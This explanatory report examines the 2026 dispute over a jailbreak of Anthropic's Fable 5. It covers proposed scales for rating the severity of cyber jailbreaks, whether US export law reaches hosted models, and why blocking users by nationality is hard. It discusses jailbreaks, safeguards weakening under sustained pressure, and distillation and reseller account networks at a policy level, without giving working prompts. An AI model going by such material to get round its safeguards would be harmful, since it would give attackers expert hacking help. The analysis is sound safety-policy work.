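This is better evidence for the strength of Fable 5's safeguards than Anthropic's own statements, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model. But FAR.AI used a basic set of attacks built from published techniques, and a skilled attacker would invent new ones. It also looked only for universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one like Amazon's would not have counted. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 may well be possible, since the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one before launch.

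The AI safety startup Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the same is true of safeguards against hacking, a short test will overstate how well a model resists a patient attacker.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Since jailbreaks will keep appearing, developers and governments need a way to decide which ones are urgent. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with other companies in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, whose report had led to the June order. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate ordinary security flaws from 0 to 10.

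An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
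| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many attempts | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

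Capability gain depends on how useful the output is to someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting skill the user needs. A jailbreak could therefore help experts a great deal and still be very hard to use.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

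If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the level given by the sum but never lower it. For example, Anthropic says the assessor might raise it if the jailbreak has produced something alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with other known jailbreaks.

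*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a prompt that produces a database attack found in ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic proposed using the scale to decide how quickly to respond. It said it would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks. It was also setting up a team to watch around the clock for important reports.

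### Scoring Log4Shell and the June jailbreak

The zero rule explains why Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model find this flaw in December 2021, just before it becomes public. No other tool can find it, so the capability gain is large. But if the jailbreak finds nothing else, it scores zero for breadth, and the total could be too low for a critical flaw in software used all over the internet. The assessor can then raise the level. If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, the capability gain would be zero and the result would be CJS-0.

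The June jailbreak can be scored the same way, first on the facts as Anthropic states them and then on what the government fears. Both scores are only illustrations.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak added no capability and scores CJS-0.

The government feared that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. If the technique would have given them the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5, the capability gain would be at or near the maximum. Breadth would be above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponization is uncertain, since Anthropic has not said how much skill the technique required. Discoverability could be scored low or high. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a low score, but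 its researchers had found it within about two days, so others might have found it too. The result would be far above CJS-0, and the assessor could raise it further.

The two scores are so far apart because they are based on different assumptions about what the technique could do with harder targets. A scale can't establish which assumption is correct, but it does show that the technique would have been worth testing on harder targets before anyone imposed or resisted an order.

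The draft also doesn't fully account for the government's fears. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores lower if it is hard to find and hard to use, which makes sense if the worry is ordinary criminals. An intelligence service has skilled staff and plenty of time, so these obstacles would do much less to stop it.

### Problems with the scale

A jailbreak's score can fall even if the developer fixes nothing. The assessor compares the jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the capability gain shrinks as public models improve. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what one jailbreak adds to the danger. But if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 will add less to what attackers already have, so its score can fall even though the total danger has risen. FAR.AI's results suggest this is a real possibility, and *Introducing the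 AI Security Leaderboard*, the organisation's own account of the test, argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 used by a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks. The number of companies and models that a technique affects makes up 40% of the score, and its flexibility and the danger of its output make up the rest. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the formula doesn't account for what attackers could already get elsewhere. A technique that works on every company's model would therefore get a high score from 0DIN, even if its output gave attackers nothing new and Anthropic's draft rated it CJS-0.

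Another problem is that the scores are added up, so a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly can still get a high total if it is broad, easy to use and well known. Assessors cannot correct this because they may never lower the result.

Experience with CVSS also suggests caution about severity scores. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be in theory but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or which systems it exposes. It cites research finding that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on the scores. Scoring jailbreaks has the same problem, because bypassing the safeguards on a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than bypassing those on a model that can operate a company's servers, even if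 the technique is identical.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It wrote the draft days after it had lost more than two weeks of sales because of a jailbreak, and it made capability gain the deciding axis, which was the one where its own case was strongest. The choice may still be right, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is hard to call dangerous. The rule against lowering a score also limits how far a company can understate its own problems. But the company doing the scoring still chooses which weaker models to use for comparison and which targets to test.

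The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and favors an independent owner such as OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral either, but his objection to company ownership holds whoever ends up owning the framework.

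### The industry's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari says in *Explained* that the framework aims to provide a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards.

The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it also has four scores, each from zero to three, for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A capability gain of three means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as the same model without safeguards, which for Fable 5 would be roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. On this scale too, the June jailbreak would score zero for capability gain if Anthropic's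 account is correct, and perhaps three if the government's fears are justified.

The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should keep a famous but nearly useless jailbreak from getting a high rating, a problem Anthropic's draft could not prevent. The Forum also says that ordinary security practices should deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, and that a zero does not mean it is harmless. The baseline for capability gain still changes as other models improve.

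Several competing companies support this version, which makes it more likely to become a standard, but it is not one yet. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cybersecurity, so neither would help in a dispute over a jailbreak that exposed dangerous biological information.

### Who does the scoring

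For now, the developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak of its own model is. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and reviews them itself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has better contacts than most researchers. Even so, he writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves when to fix them and do not promise to act. Amazon's report was unusual because its chief executive could take the matter to the treasury secretary.

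The government has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but outsiders cannot see it. The White House finalised it by the beginning of August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even say that one had taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether officials would give a jailbreak the same rating as the company that has to fix it.

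## Does US export law cover access to a hosted model?

The Commerce Department could require Anthropic to get a licence only if US export law covers a foreign customer sending Fable 5 a question and getting an answer. No court has decided whether it does. The department has a good case for controlling the model's weights, but a much weaker one for controlling the answers that ordinary customers receive.

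The relevant statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses.

### What the letter required

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a country, and deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

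BIS uses is-informed letters because they take effect immediately, whereas a new regulation normally has to go through public notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually require a licence for dealings with particular customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. They are confidential, and a broader public rule often follows. The department had never before used one to cover a company's dealings with every foreigner.

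### The two legal grounds

According to law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The text on FindLaw requires the commerce secretary to control exports of these technologies and specifically allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Is-informed letters are therefore a legitimate way to use this power. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments, including Defense, State and Energy. That process must include a public comment period and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development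 in the US, and whether controls would stop it from spreading.

The other was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, one of the military-intelligence controls that BIS introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The current text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers any item under the regulations. BIS can require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or organisation of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews these licence applications with a presumption of denial. Read literally, the rule would apply that presumption even to an application to supply a customer in Canada.

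Section 4817 can apply to the whole world, but only to technology that the government has already identified. Section 744.22 does not require this identification, but it covers only particular countries and their military intelligence services. Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the government can use them to restrict access to a hosted model only if that access counts as one of these.

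### The government's argument

Reuters asked the Commerce Department about its legal authority, but the department did not respond, according to the report in the Miami Herald. Outside lawyers have had to reconstruct the argument from the letter. It needs four premises:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the export rules control.
2. Anthropic releases that technology when the model answers a prompt.
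3. Releasing it to a foreign person is an export, even inside the US.
4. The risk justifies requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country.

### Is the model controlled technology?

The regulations define technology as, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name any item for which the two models are needed. The firm also says the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

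The government's best reply is that a model's weights are clearly technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, but it agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The first premise is therefore defensible if "the model" means its weights, but the government then has to explain how customers who never receive the weights have received the technology.

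Another objection is that the regulations don't cover published software. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was on general sale. The government would struggle to reply that Anthropic sold only answers and never published the software, because its own second premise is that answering a prompt releases the model. If that is true, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to anyone willing to pay, which looks a lot like publication. The exception is much less useful for Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use.

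The government also has to show that it identified the technology as section 4817 requires. The Act does not define "emerging" or "foundational", as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, so the government has a lot of freedom to decide what to identify. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that no other department reviewed the June decision, so that decision cannot have been the required identification. The Commerce Department would have to point to an earlier process that covered AI models, or rely on the military-intelligence provision alone.

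### Does answering a prompt release the model?

The second premise is the weakest. A 2016 BIS rule explains what counts as a release. According to Harvard Law Review, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release under this rule, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology, because the technology has to be revealed. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code.

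BIS had also told companies for years that cloud services were mostly outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code to the user. The cloud industry has widely relied on these opinions, and they were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

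Advisory opinions are only guidance, and the Commerce Department is free to change its mind. But US courts generally expect an agency to acknowledge and explain such a change, especially when companies have relied on the old position, and Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter.

A better argument for controlling access is the risk of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions, it may eventually gain much of what the weights would have given it. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, because it has often warned about it. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that in September 2026 the company attributed unauthorised distillation to several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot.

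The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the risk of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chatbot's answers as a release of the model, because the regulations already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. They leave object code, the version a computer runs and people mostly can't read, out of the definition of a deemed export. Yet a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, the readable version that programmers write.

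The comparison is useful only for foreign persons inside the US, because sending software abroad is an export whether or not anyone can read it. But a customer abroad doesn't receive Fable 5's software either. If a cloud company runs the model in a foreign data centre, the weights have left the country, and the government would have a much stronger case for controlling that transfer.

Preventing distillation is also a poor justification for the order Lutnick issued. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so preventing it might justify limits on how many questions a customer can ask or on which laboratories can have accounts, but it does not justify requiring a licence for a single question from a Canadian programmer.

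### Could an answer itself be the export?

Rozenshtein suggests an argument that avoids the problem of release. Some of a model's answers might be information that people need to develop or use items the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Such an answer could itself count as technology, and Anthropic clearly releases it to the user.

The government could also use this theory to argue that the advisory opinions on cloud services don't cover frontier models. A user who asks a frontier model for a working exploit gets expertise from it that someone renting a computer would have to supply themselves.

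Harvard Law Review raises two objections. First, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models rather than for particular kinds of answer, and it did not specify which controlled items the answers would help to develop. Second, the letter applied before anyone had asked a question, when the answers did not yet exist. Foreign users therefore had at most potential access to the answers, which BIS has said is not a release.

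Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so the theory would most naturally support a rule against giving foreigners certain kinds of answers. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign access needs a further justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how much Amazon's jailbreak unlocked, a technical point that is still disputed.

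### Foreign persons inside the United States

The third premise is the easiest to defend. The deemed export rule is part of the regulations, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Congress has effectively accepted it by leaving it in place.

The rule clearly matters for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of them may work directly with the weights, and giving them access is probably a release. Rozenshtein warns that this could have backfired by locking out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. He also argues that it would make recruiting abroad very hard for American AI companies in the long run. Employees who only use the finished model through a chat window are in the same position as customers, so the doubts about whether the model's answers count as releasing it apply to them too.

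A deemed export counts as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to a German engineer in California, for example, counts as exporting it to Germany. Germany is not on the military-intelligence list, so the government still has to explain why her access requires a licence.

### Why every country?

Mayer Brown thinks BIS had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the model capabilities described in news reports. But the firm considers it unprecedented to require a licence on that basis for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

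The definition of a military-intelligence "end use" covers only developing, producing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. Asking a chatbot how to break into a bank's network would not obviously count. However, the provision also applies when the organisation itself might obtain the item. If the government fears that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, will use Mythos 5, it does not need to show that the GRU would use the model to build or repair anything.

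The best argument for a worldwide requirement is the risk of diversion, where an item sold to one customer ends up with another. A ban limited to listed countries would miss a Russian or Chinese agent who opened an account through a company in a third country, and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. Lutnick seems to have had a similar concern, because he wrote in his letter of 26 June, as Axios describes it, that the department had evaluated "diversion risks".

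But this argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that a spy might want. The regulation refers to "specific exports", and all use by all foreigners is hard to describe that way. Section 4817 also requires the commerce secretary to consider which countries the US already restricts, who will use the technology and for what. The letter made no such distinctions. The June exemption for listed organisations and their foreign staff shows that a narrower requirement was possible, at least for Mythos 5.

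Lutnick kept his legal theory when he relaxed the order. The exemption, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, still described the release of the model to the exempted organisations as an export, or as a deemed export for foreign staff in the US.

### The bill on remote access

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power.

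A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an existing law means, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has. BIS's support for the bill is stronger evidence. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had lobbied for it, apparently because the agency thought the statute had to change. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

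Even if US export law covers access to a hosted model, the government would have to show that the model is a controlled item. The bill would fix the argument's second premise, but not its first or fourth.

### Other laws the government could use

The government might have relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, the president can use it to restrict "transactions" as well as exports, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. On its face, the act fits a hosted model better than a law about exports does.

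The Harvard Law Review nevertheless argues that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have been an even weaker basis for the June order. One existing emergency declaration covers threats to American information technology, but the government wrote it to control imports and to target foreign adversaries, not foreigners in general. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. And the act bars the president from restricting "informational materials". That exemption protects the free flow of publications and might cover a model's answers.

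Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. But the commerce secretary cannot use section 4817 to control any technology described in the part of the emergency-powers statute that contains the protection. Whether a model or its answers are informational materials could therefore become an issue under the first of the two grounds Lutnick gave.

The government could also formally list frontier models as controlled items. BIS gives each type of controlled item a classification number, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one for the weights of advanced AI models. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

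Mayer Brown suggests a quicker option, 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent listing. BIS could publish technical thresholds there, so every developer would know which models the government was concerned about. This would be much fairer than a private letter to one company. But if the listing covered only the weights, a customer who never receives them would still not need a licence.

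### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion said losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, because AI was advancing so fast that the company could never recover the ground it lost to competitors while the model was unavailable. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because nothing would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

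Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the case. During the suit, its spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

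Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. By 7 July Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never ruled on any of the four premises. If future orders also last only a few weeks, and the affected developer prefers to negotiate, courts may not rule on them either.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions about the order and gave him until 26 June to answer. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

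Some of the questions addressed the weak points in the legal argument. The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that section 4817 requires, and if not, what entitled it to skip them. They asked for the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

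Kessler gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said BIS doesn't necessarily put is-informed letters through the review it uses for licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a worldwide licence requirement on its own, while an application to serve one customer under it would normally go to those three departments. His answer covers is-informed letters in general, but not section 4817's separate requirement that an interagency process first identify the technology.

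Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. A developer that believes this may cooperate even if its lawyers expect the government to lose in court, because its new model could stop being competitive before the case is won.

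### The November rule on computing power

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips, not to models. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they had been renting time on them in data centres elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia. The rule is meant to stop them from training advanced models that way.

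The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send without a licence as a small order. If a data centre already has the chips and starts renting them to such a company, that change of use also needs permission. VOA reports that some operators already providing these services have until 17 February 2027 to get it.

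| | June letter to Anthropic | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Two AI models | Advanced chips and the servers that contain them |
| Whose access it restricted | Every foreign person | Companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or owned by companies based there |
| Threshold | None | A set amount of computing power |
| How companies learned of it | A confidential letter to one company | A published rule, with 60 days for comments |
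| What left the US | Answers to prompts, unless the weights were abroad | Physical chips |

The most important legal difference is that providing access to a model on American servers involves no shipment comparable to a chip export. When a company ships a chip to Malaysia, it is plainly exporting something, and BIS can attach conditions to that export.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. It is now restricting some of those services without the new statute it had asked for. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports BIS's position that part of this is not new, because an October 2023 rule had already banned sending chips abroad to provide computing power to Chinese companies, even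 though that rule did not expressly mention such services.

If BIS's new position stands, the government could cite it as proof that the old advice on cloud services is no longer reliable. But the government would still need to explain why a model's answers should count as an export when no hardware or weights have moved.

The rule may also affect hosted models indirectly. WilmerHale reads it as requiring chip exporters to look beyond a data centre's direct customers, who might be training or providing AI models for a Chinese company. But the rule sets no general limit on who can use a finished model. It also formally removes the classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, as Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As of early December, the Commerce Department did not appear to have issued a further rule on access to hosted models.

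## Why is it hard to block users by nationality or region?

Anthropic had to comply with the June letter the evening it arrived, regardless of how a court might later have ruled. To comply without a shutdown, it would have had to identify the foreign persons among what it described as hundreds of millions of people. An online business usually knows roughly where a customer is connecting from and which country's bank issued their card, but its ordinary sales records don't show the customer's nationality.

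### Location, residence, nationality and ownership

A rule meant to keep foreigners from using a model can be based on where users currently are, where they live, their citizenship or immigration status, or who owns the company they work for. For most people, the choice makes no difference. A US citizen at home in Ohio who works for an American-owned company would be allowed access under any of these criteria. The table shows some people and companies for whom the choice does matter.

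| User | Only users now in the US | Only users who live in the US | No foreign persons | No Chinese-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican citizen with US permanent residence, living in Texas | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| US citizen working in Paris for a month | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Canadian on a work visa at a US firm in Seattle | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
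| Japanese tourist in Florida | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| US subsidiary of a Chinese group, incorporated in Delaware | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The June order mainly restricted access by foreign persons, which was a poor match for the government's concern about foreign military intelligence. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2020), a foreign owner does not make an American company a foreign person, so a foreign-owned Delaware subsidiary could have kept its account. Its Chinese employees would have needed a licence unless they had permanent residence or protected status. A Canadian in Seattle with neither status would have lost access.

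It is less clear whether the US citizen in Paris needed a licence, because the letter also covered sending the models abroad, according to the Harvard Law Review. If answering a prompt from France counts as sending them abroad, she needed one too. To be safe, Anthropic would have had to check both nationality and location.

The legal terms are easy to confuse. The same statute also defines a "United States person", and for export controls that term includes anyone who is in the country. The Japanese tourist is therefore both a foreign person and a United States person. A compliance team that used the wrong definition would give every visitor access. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, warns that the meaning varies between sets of export rules and sometimes within one set. The rules for military goods also consider a person's past citizenships, which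 a current passport may not show.

### Network addresses

Every request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and commercial databases match these addresses to places. A lookup takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. It shows roughly where the connection enters the internet, but not who is using it.

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared the locations listed in four major IP geolocation databases with the known locations of connections in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Databases tend to store one location for each block of addresses, and about 70% of the mobile blocks spanned more than 100 km. Failure rates were much higher in Africa (66–72%) and Asia (53–61%) than in Europe (9–20%).

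These figures measure errors in distance, most of which don't change the country. A 200 km error in Kansas still places the user in the United States, but in Detroit or Singapore it can place the user in another country. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined addresses whose recorded locations seemed wrong. Its method times how long data takes to reach an address and return, which limits how far away the address can be. It placed about 1,900 of the addresses it corrected, or 30%, in a different country from the one in the databases. The share among all addresses would be much lower. Compared with the new method, the databases put too many of these addresses in the UK, France and Germany and too few in China, so a block that relied on them could miss some users in China.

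Users can also hide their location. RTÉ reports that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. EU data protection law generally treats IP addresses as personal data, but companies already log them for security, so using them to restrict access by region adds little legal difficulty.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

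Verifying a phone number shows that the user can receive messages on a particular country's phone system. It takes about a minute and costs little, although the company then has to protect another piece of personal data. But the Canadian in Seattle probably has an American number, and the +1 prefix covers Canada and much of the Caribbean as well as the US. People also keep their numbers when they move abroad, and some services rent numbers out.

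A developer can tell from a payment card where a bank issued it. Anthropic tells customers on its support pages to make sure their billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported location. This check is also fast and cheap, because the payment system already carries the information. But the card's origin is weak evidence of nationality, since American banks serve foreign residents. People on a free plan may have no card on file, and one company card can pay for thousands of employees.

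A company can combine these signals to guess where someone lives. If the address, phone number and card all point to France, the user probably lives there. But even if all the signals correctly showed that the Canadian lives in Seattle, the June order would still have required a licence for her.

### Identity documents

Only some kinds of identity document can prove a person's nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check the company uses in some cases, such as before giving access to certain features. The user presents a physical government-issued document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, and says the process usually takes less than five minutes.

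This check confirms who someone is, but often not their status under export law. A US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, because states also issue licences to foreign residents. A passport does prove citizenship, but the Mexican citizen in Texas would show a Mexican passport and look like a foreign person unless the check also asked for proof of permanent residence. Refugees and people with asylum could also be mistaken for foreign persons, and may have no current passport.

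Anthropic gives no error rate for the check. Its support page says that blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults can cause failures, and that users who run out of attempts can ask the company to review their case. At five minutes each, 100 million people would spend more than 8 million hours on the check, and even a small failure rate would leave staff with a very large number of cases to review.

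Privacy is a bigger obstacle for identity checks than for the other signals. When Anthropic announced the checks in April 2026, some users worried about how the company would store and use their data, according to TechRadar. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, holds the documents and selfies under contractual limits, and that it does not train its models on them. EU law also sets stricter conditions for biometric data, such as a face scan that identifies someone.

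### Company records and customers' promises

A business customer's incorporation papers usually show whether the company itself is a foreign person. Public registers make this fairly quick to check, and company records raise fewer privacy problems than passports. Ownership takes longer to check because someone has to trace each large shareholder to its ultimate parent, and some countries keep ownership information private. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, and that the shell company does not disclose the connection. Even complete records do not show the nationality of the people who work at a company.

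The developer can instead ask customers to attest that only US persons will use the model. An attestation takes minutes, costs almost nothing and can use the exact legal definition of a US person, but it proves only that someone was willing to sign it. An American bank would hesitate to make a false statement to a supplier that is under federal orders, whereas a front company would not.

To sign honestly, the bank has to find out its employees' immigration status, and US employment law limits how it can do this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that employers should check only workers whose positions require controlled items. They should also keep this check separate from Form I-9, which confirms a new employee's right to work. The bank can't simply search its personnel files, because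 employees choose which documents to show for Form I-9, and these often don't reveal their citizenship or immigration status.

Large employers have made mistakes when checking nationality. General Motors combined its export-control check with its check on the right to work, and required permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment. The National Law Review reports that the company agreed to end this requirement in a settlement.

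### Users the developer never sees

These checks identify the account holder, who is often not the person using the model. Cloud companies such as AWS have their own contracts with customers, so Anthropic would need each of them to check nationality on its behalf.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but unauthorised resellers supply people there and have a strong incentive not to help enforce the restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. The network mixed requests from Chinese laboratories with those of unrelated customers, which made the laboratories harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account in such a network, a new one replaced it.

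When a customer builds a product on a model, the model's developer doesn't see who uses that product, even if everyone involved is honest. A Canadian nurse might use an American company's medical assistant without knowing it was built on Claude, and Anthropic wouldn't know she was using it.

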